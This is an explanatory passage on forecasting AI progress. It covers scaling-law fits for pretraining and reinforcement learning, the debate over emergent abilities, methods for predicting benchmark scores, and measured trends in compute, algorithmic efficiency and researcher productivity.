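The two versions give nearly the same loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the gap between them doubles at 100 times the compute. The old forecast for the larger run, 1.81, is slightly below the new estimate of the irreducible loss, which no model could beat on that text. The new constants are also far from exact. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, because a higher B with a higher β fits the data almost as well.

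DeepMind's practical advice held up better than the constants in its formula. Its other two methods of analysis had already pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio it used for Chinchilla, and the corrected formula gives the same answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the analysis in several ways and found that the advice to increase model size and data together still held.

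### Forecasts of runs still in progress

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4, then its largest model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are fitted constants (b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows). OpenAI fitted the formula to models that each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

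OpenAI describes its forecast as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4's final loss on the fitted curve, but it gives no figure for the error. It also kept GPT-4's size and compute secret and published the forecast only after it knew the result, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the success.

Marin, an open research project at Open Athena, registers its forecasts publicly before the training runs finish. Its Delphi models share one training recipe, with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, reports that the team predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself.

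Stating errors as percentages of the total loss makes such forecasts look better than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. With Besiroglu's constants, only 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is reducible. An error of 1% in the total is therefore an error of about 13% in the reducible part, roughly the change a developer would get from doubling or halving the compute. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 15% more or less compute. That is still a very good forecast for a run 300 times larger, and neither I. J. Good nor David Levy's chess players had anything comparable, but it applies only to one fixed training recipe.

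Marin's next large model, trained with a new recipe, is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion out of 129 billion. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model came within 1% of its registered forecast. It was also 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on the team's chips. A forecast based on the Delphi curve would have missed that improvement, which is several times larger than the forecasting error.

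### Reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts are about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for solving problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for this stage as for pretraining, but developers have been scaling it up quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, where they look for a scaling law for this stage.

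They measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct. It can't go above 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, about the value they fitted for their own recipe, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

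Their main test used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They set 1,000 problems aside and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), leaving out the very beginning, and extended it to 100,000. The pass rates from the rest of the run followed the extended curve closely. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

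Khatri and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of two or three, compared with 300 for Delphi and 10,000 for GPT-4. They also predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, which is easier than predicting a large model from small ones. A developer can use this method to decide whether to continue a run, but it is of little help in predicting next year's models.

The ceiling also depends on details of the recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in one step of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared recipes only on short runs would have picked the wrong one. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

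It is less clear whether a forecaster can see the ceiling in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only at amounts of compute that most runs never reach. Some researchers therefore use a log-linear law, under which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. The study fitted both this law and a curve with a ceiling, and each matched the data used for fitting almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable for maths and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

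Two curves that fit the same data equally well can still give very different forecasts, a problem Halley had with Jupiter and Saturn. Suppose the true curve is the S-shaped one with s = 1, and a forecaster has data only from half of C_mid to twice C_mid. The model makes a third of its total gain by the start of that range and two thirds by the end, and a log-linear law fits the data very well. One doubling past the range, the log-linear forecast is too high by only 3% of the total gain. After three doublings it is too high by 23% and has passed the ceiling.

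Researchers have also begun to connect pretraining with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss did consistently better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship was tighter when there was more of it. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size, batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning follow power laws in compute. If these results hold for larger models, developers will be able to plan both stages from small runs. However, researchers have studied scaling in reinforcement learning for only a few years, compared with about a decade for pretraining.

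### Compute at the time of use

Hoffmann's formula also leaves out the compute that a model uses to answer a question. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 20,000 tokens takes about ten times as much compute as one of 2,000. Models trained to reason use the extra tokens to work through a problem before answering. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum output length in training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. It eventually overtook the version with the shorter limit, as the fitted curve had predicted.

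Another way to use more compute when running a model is to have it try a problem several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. This helps only if something, such as a program's tests, can pick out the correct attempt. Attempts by the same model are also not fully independent, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time.

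*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's compute, they could train a model of 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Besiroglu's constants give this model a loss of 2.03, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. But each token it produces costs a tenth as much, so it could write answers ten times as long for the same money. We can't tell from the loss which model would solve more problems.

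### Where the constants stop applying

The constants in Hoffmann's formula describe models trained with one recipe on one source of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to diffusion models, which produce a passage by refining all of it over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The best model size and amount of text grew with compute at similar rates, but for a given compute budget these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as DeepMind's advice suggests.

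The effect of the data source is harder to isolate. In one comparison, most of the difference between datasets was apparently a fitting error. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's budget DeepMind's formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters, while DeepMind's runs on C4, a different collection of web text, point to 73 billion. The 40 billion figure came from the faulty fit, and Besiroglu's constants give about 72 billion for the same budget. Better evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter, as Besiroglu and colleagues report.

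Developers also change the data during a run. In August 2026 Marin began training a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a standard test of how well models predict text. Pretraining finished on 5 November. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that by then the team had changed the mix of data and twice increased the length of text the model reads at once. Hoffmann's formula has no term for either change.

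Even with a fixed recipe, prediction errors grow with distance from the fitted runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalysed DeepMind's data. The formula fits the whole set well, but when the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a hint of this, since the small, medium and large runs in their data gave different estimates of the best model size.

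A formula that fits the data more closely does not always predict much better beyond the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that, in one test, had roughly half the error of Hoffmann's within the fitted range but only about 6% less error on the most distant runs. In another test, with a different choice of runs to fit, the new formula cut the error on the most distant runs by more than 80%. A forecaster therefore needs to test a formula on larger runs that were not used in the fit.

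A limited supply of text may push developers outside the range these experiments covered. Hoffmann's runs used less than one full pass through the data, so D counts text that the model has not seen before. With Besiroglu's constants, no model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could get below a loss of 1.89, however large it was. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, expect this limit to matter because compute is growing much faster than the amount of text on the web. They found that repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually makes the model overfit, meaning that it memorises its training data and does worse on new text. When they penalised large parameters about 30 times as strongly as usual, loss again fell as a power law in model size. This gives developers a way to lower loss with limited text, but forecasters need to fit a new curve to predict the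 results.

### Why a scaling law cannot give a date

Kepler's third law includes time as a variable, but Hoffmann's formula calculates loss only from the number of parameters and training tokens, so it would give the same loss for a training run in 2022 as for an identical run in 2032.

Any date therefore depends on how fast the inputs grow. The larger run in the worked example needs 100 times Chinchilla's compute and has a predicted loss of 1.89 with the corrected constants. Developers would reach it in 6.6 years if the compute for the largest runs doubled every year, in 3.3 years if it quadrupled every year, and in 2.2 years if it quadrupled and better recipes also halved the compute required each year. The formula is the same in all three cases, and the dates differ by a factor of three because of assumptions about spending, chips and research that no scaling experiment can test.

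## Predicting abilities from loss

Hoffmann's formula predicts a model's loss, but forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires predicting what models will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that we can't predict abilities from loss. We can extrapolate a measure such as perplexity, but nobody knows which level of perplexity brings which level of skill at chess, let alone the ability to kill everyone. In Muehlhauser and Salamon's terms, perplexity is regular enough to extrapolate, but we don't know which level would mark a milestone.

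Perplexity is loss expressed on a different scale:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always chooses among k equally likely tokens, its perplexity is k. Besiroglu's constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, which is a perplexity of 7.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. With 100 times the compute, perplexity falls to 6.6, but we cannot infer from either perplexity whether the model can play chess.

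Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a large gain in one skill may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a chess move, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The overall loss then falls by only 0.0002. Marin's best forecast was off by up to 0.2%, or about 0.004 on a loss of 2, which is 20 times as large as that drop.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Even a forecaster who knows how often a model gets each small step right can be surprised by its results on a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The model completes the task with probability p^50, which is about 0.5% when p is 90% and about 60% when p is 99%.

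In this table the error rate halves from each row to the next:

| Error rate per step | Success on 1 step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.8% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

The first of these models has a 60% chance of failing every task in a test of 100 tasks with 50 steps each. With a score of zero, the model would seem far from having the ability, even though halving its error rate three times would raise its success rate above 50%.

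Real tasks don't fit this formula exactly. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes will do better than p^50, but one that can't do one of the steps at all will fail every time, however good it is at the other 49.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The paper concludes that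 nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Experts can easily misread why a model fails a test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

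In 2023 came a reply from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring rule creates the jumps. Their explanation is the 50-step calculation applied to tokens. Since loss is −ln p, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting all n tokens of an answer right is roughly

accuracy ≈ e^(−n × loss)

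If examiners give credit only for a perfect answer, a smooth fall in loss produces a jump in the score, and the jump is sharper for longer answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of as right or wrong. Under the strict right-or-wrong scoring, a much larger set of questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Stricter scoring also made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities.

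Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that loss was already improving while scores were still at chance, but noted that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise. Milestones are also usually all-or-nothing. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with only one wrong digit, so a forecaster can't remove the jump by choosing a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

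Scoring rules that give partial credit do not always remove this threshold either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability the models gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

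### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 reply, then worked with another team to find where multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the calculation of these scores step by step, for five model families and 12 benchmarks. The first step was the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the answers on offer cut that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

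Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose it gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong answer, it chooses that answer and scores nothing. These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, so a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question to predict the score. The Brier score, a smoother measure that removed some of the jumps in the 2023 work, did not solve this problem.

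### Jumps inside the network

Some jumps do come from the network itself. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models that abruptly learned abilities such as copying a string, at points in training that varied with their random starting parameters. Each ability appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern. When the researchers copied that pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often. Such sudden gains fit Michaud's theory of separately learned skills.

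A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind an ability can sometimes predict a jump in that ability before it happens. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a component that connects each token to the one before it. The order in which the models formed this component matched the order in which they learned induction almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match), and the typical lead time was about 15% of the training run.

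However, the component alone did not reliably predict induction. In a test language where the component was useful for other reasons, it also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Howe avoided these false alarms by requiring a combination of signals. The method works for small models and for abilities whose precursors researchers have already found, but they have not found precursors for any ability as broad as office work.

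### Predicting scores from smaller models

Forecasters can also skip the mechanism and fit a curve to test scores. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before training finished. The formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose that, for one problem, ten times the compute halves −ln(pass rate). Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of the pass rate, so as compute rises tenfold each time, the pass rate goes from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The formula can therefore produce a steep rise from almost nothing.

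OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method needs problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI was predicting how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

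Programming may also have been easier to predict than many other abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

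Small changes in method also affected the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice of text for measuring perplexity determined which of two training datasets looked better. Scores on CommonsenseQA, another test, followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. The 39% figure therefore depends on the models and tests, and researchers could raise it with better measurements. Lourie and colleagues found that one task seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar.

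A team at Apple did better under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The team took a formula of the same form as OpenAI's, adjusted it for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and fitted it to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. They then used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

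They also found that predicting scores directly from compute was more accurate than predicting loss first. The direct predictions were off by 1.5 points on average. Predictions that went from compute to the loss on the correct answers, and then to the score, were off by 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the score.

Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mix fixed, and fitted curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained models on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and maths stayed at chance, so curves fitted to one data mix would have been useless for predicting scores on the other.

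### What loss can tell us

Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement about how well loss predicts abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore measure which score goes with each loss, at least on tests where scores change regularly with loss.

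Across developers, the connection between loss and ability is weak. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and by their scores on six hard tests in maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The models came from six families, with different training data and different later stages of training. The average rank correlation between loss and test scores was only 0.36.

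Patel and colleagues got much closer with a different measurement. They showed each model a solution written by an expert (here, a stronger AI model) and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step, so this measurement can show progress while the model's score is still zero. They combined several such statistics to rank the models, with an average correlation of 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose the combination.

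They also used the method to predict a model's final scores on ten standard tests from the first 80,000 steps of a 1.4-million-step training run. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from loss and 5.5 when predicting from compute. This is among the best results of 2026, but it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. They did not try to use the method to forecast scores on the hard reasoning tests or on tasks where a model has to act over many steps.

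In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores instead of fitting a formula, using records from 144 training runs of open models. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's current probabilities for individual tokens, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. The usual S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future losses. The network also gave a range for each prediction. These ranges were well calibrated, containing the result 77.6% of the time against a target of 80%.

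Averaging the probabilities of individual tokens can hide information that is useful for forecasting. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the network's average error was 0.9 points when it was given only earlier scores. Adding the average probability doubled the error to 1.8 points, whereas the error was 0.5 points when the network was given the probabilities of individual tokens.

### Predicting one test from others

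Outsiders usually cannot run small versions of a company's next model, and often don't know how much compute the company used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Fabricio F., 2026) found no published training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. But outsiders can see how models score on public tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They found that one combination of scores, roughly overall ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three combinations together accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

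Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these combinations to scores on harder tests. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of acting as an agent. They also showed that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves, which they could predict from small models. With dozens of models instead of the usual three to five, they could see the gradual part of a rise that had looked like a jump.

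But to predict GPT-4's score on a hard test, they needed its scores on the easier ones, which aren't available until the model exists. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports more recent results for the same kind of prediction. For 27 newly released models, five known scores were enough to predict the others to within 4.83 points, and ten were enough to get within 2.57. This can save testers a lot of money. To forecast a future model, someone would first have to predict the easier scores from its compute and its family's efficiency, and a new training recipe can change that efficiency.

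### Abilities that models do not yet have

All of these methods need scores above zero, or at least an existing test and model. In his Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters who extrapolate from existing scores will therefore underestimate future AI. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but he expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks AI can't do at all.

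Erdil's main example is a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, all of which were central to AI by 2025. Erdil also criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu reasons roughly that language models could affect 20% of work and that 23% of this would be worth automating, which is 4.6% of all work. Cutting costs by 15% on that share raises productivity by about 0.8%. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a better version of today's language models, but it gives no weight to work that they can't yet do.

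As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life, and developers have already trained models with more than that. But they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that each remaining factor of ten up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be the one where they succeed. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the remaining 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution didn't have.

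Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is sound. The 50-step table shows how close a model can be to an ability while scoring almost nothing, and Word in Context is a real example. But we can't estimate how often to expect new abilities from a list of those that did arrive, because it leaves out the ones people expected that did not. His 20% estimate also depends almost entirely on the range he chose. If 10³⁶ operations were enough, the same reasoning would give 50%. He gives a reason not to treat a score of zero as evidence that an ability is decades away, but his method doesn't give a reliable date.

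### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The objection from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is too strong for abilities that smaller models already show occasionally. A developer could choose a set of chess problems, measure how often small models solve them, and fit a curve to predict how often a larger model trained with the same recipe and data will solve them. Published tests of this approach have typical errors of a few percentage points when compute grows by a factor of about 7, and OpenAI had some success with a factor of 1,000. If developers quadruple their compute every year, these factors equal about 1.4 and 5 years of growth. Developers change their recipes and data long before five years pass, so the forecast is mainly useful for the next large model.

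For an ability that no model has shown, the objection still holds. Howe's precursors and Patel's expert solutions may give some warning, but only if a developer knows which component to watch for or has a worked solution to show the model. Nobody has a worked solution for "doing most of the work people are paid for", and nobody knows what score on an existing test would mean that a model can do it.

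## Measured inputs to AI progress

To get a date from a scaling law, forecasters have to predict how fast developers will increase compute and data. These inputs are the nearest thing AI has to the forces in Newton's law, because researchers can measure several of them and know roughly how they combine. AI researchers call the combination effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

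If a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The efficiency gains come from research, which depends on people, experiments and, increasingly, AI.

### Training compute and spending

When a developer publishes a model's number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), anyone can estimate its training compute as 6ND. Otherwise, researchers have to work from the number of chips and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company is secretive, all of these figures may be guesses. A twofold error hardly affects a trend measured over a decade, but it equals about half a year of recent growth, so it could hide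 a slowdown that began last year.

Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024 (*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, 2024). At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that tests AI models), estimates that compute is now growing threefold a year, in which case a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years. But he was estimating research capacity at an AI company, not the size of the largest training runs, so the two figures don't show that growth has slowed.

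Spending has grown more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more arithmetic every year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of roughly 2 to 3. On that trend, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Eight more years of the same growth would take the cost past $1 trillion, so growth has to slow at some point.

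Physical limits could stop it sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the largest training run that each of them would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of AI chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

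"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. But its range for the compute that power supplies alone would allow spans a factor of 100, which is more than three years of growth at the historical rate. The range for data is wider because it depends on how much models can learn from images and video.

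Developers could also decide to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Forecasters cannot determine from measurements of past growth whether companies will agree to do so.

### Algorithmic progress

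Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated it from more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023. They adapted Hoffmann's formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years:

L = E + A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

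Here t is the year of publication, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective parameters and data. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The uncertainty was large, with halving times ranging from roughly 5 to 14 months. Over five years, a 14-month halving time gives about a 20-fold gain, while a 5-month halving time gives about a 4,000-fold gain.

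The range is wide partly because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to estimate statistically how much of an improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual improvements behind a total gain that earlier estimates put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which accounted for less than a factor of 10. Innovations they knew only from other papers added less than another factor of 10. They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The loss of transformers fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage was small for small models and very large for big ones. With this effect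 included, the team could explain a gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

Suppose a new design is no better than the old one at 10¹⁶ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage is then a factor of 4 at 10¹⁸ operations and a factor of 256 at 10²⁴. Two researchers who each measured it at a different one of these scales would correctly report very different rates of algorithmic progress.

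If most of the efficiency gain appears only at large scale, compute and efficiency are not separate inputs, as the multiplication at the start of the section assumes. A shortage of power or chips would slow both. A forecaster who lowered the forecast for compute growth but left algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year would be too optimistic.

### The falling cost of a given score

Users can observe the price of running a model more easily than the compute used to train it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

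Individual cases differ a lot from the average. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. The cost reflects cheaper chips and smaller models, but also what companies choose to charge, so a chip shortage or weaker competition could slow the fall without any change in the technology. The trend helps a forecaster predict when an existing ability will be cheap enough for wide use, but not when models will gain a new one.

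### How much faster researchers work with AI

Better algorithms come from researchers who think of ideas and from the compute they use to test them. Both Kwa and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, use a rough formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the speed of every researcher and their compute stays the same, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

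According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated that eight times the code would give √8, or about 2.8, times the research output, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and output depends equally on code and on everything else. He got almost the same answer when he assumed that code and other work were easier, or harder, to substitute for each other.

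The result is more sensitive to how useful the code is. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, or researchers may be producing tools they hardly need. Kwa's best estimate was about 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a speedup in algorithmic progress of about 1.7 times.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that avoids some of these assumptions. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result describes early-2025 tools, but it is a good reason to distrust what people report about their own speed. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) concluded in May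 that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report was weak evidence. It also criticised the survey's sample size and question framing.

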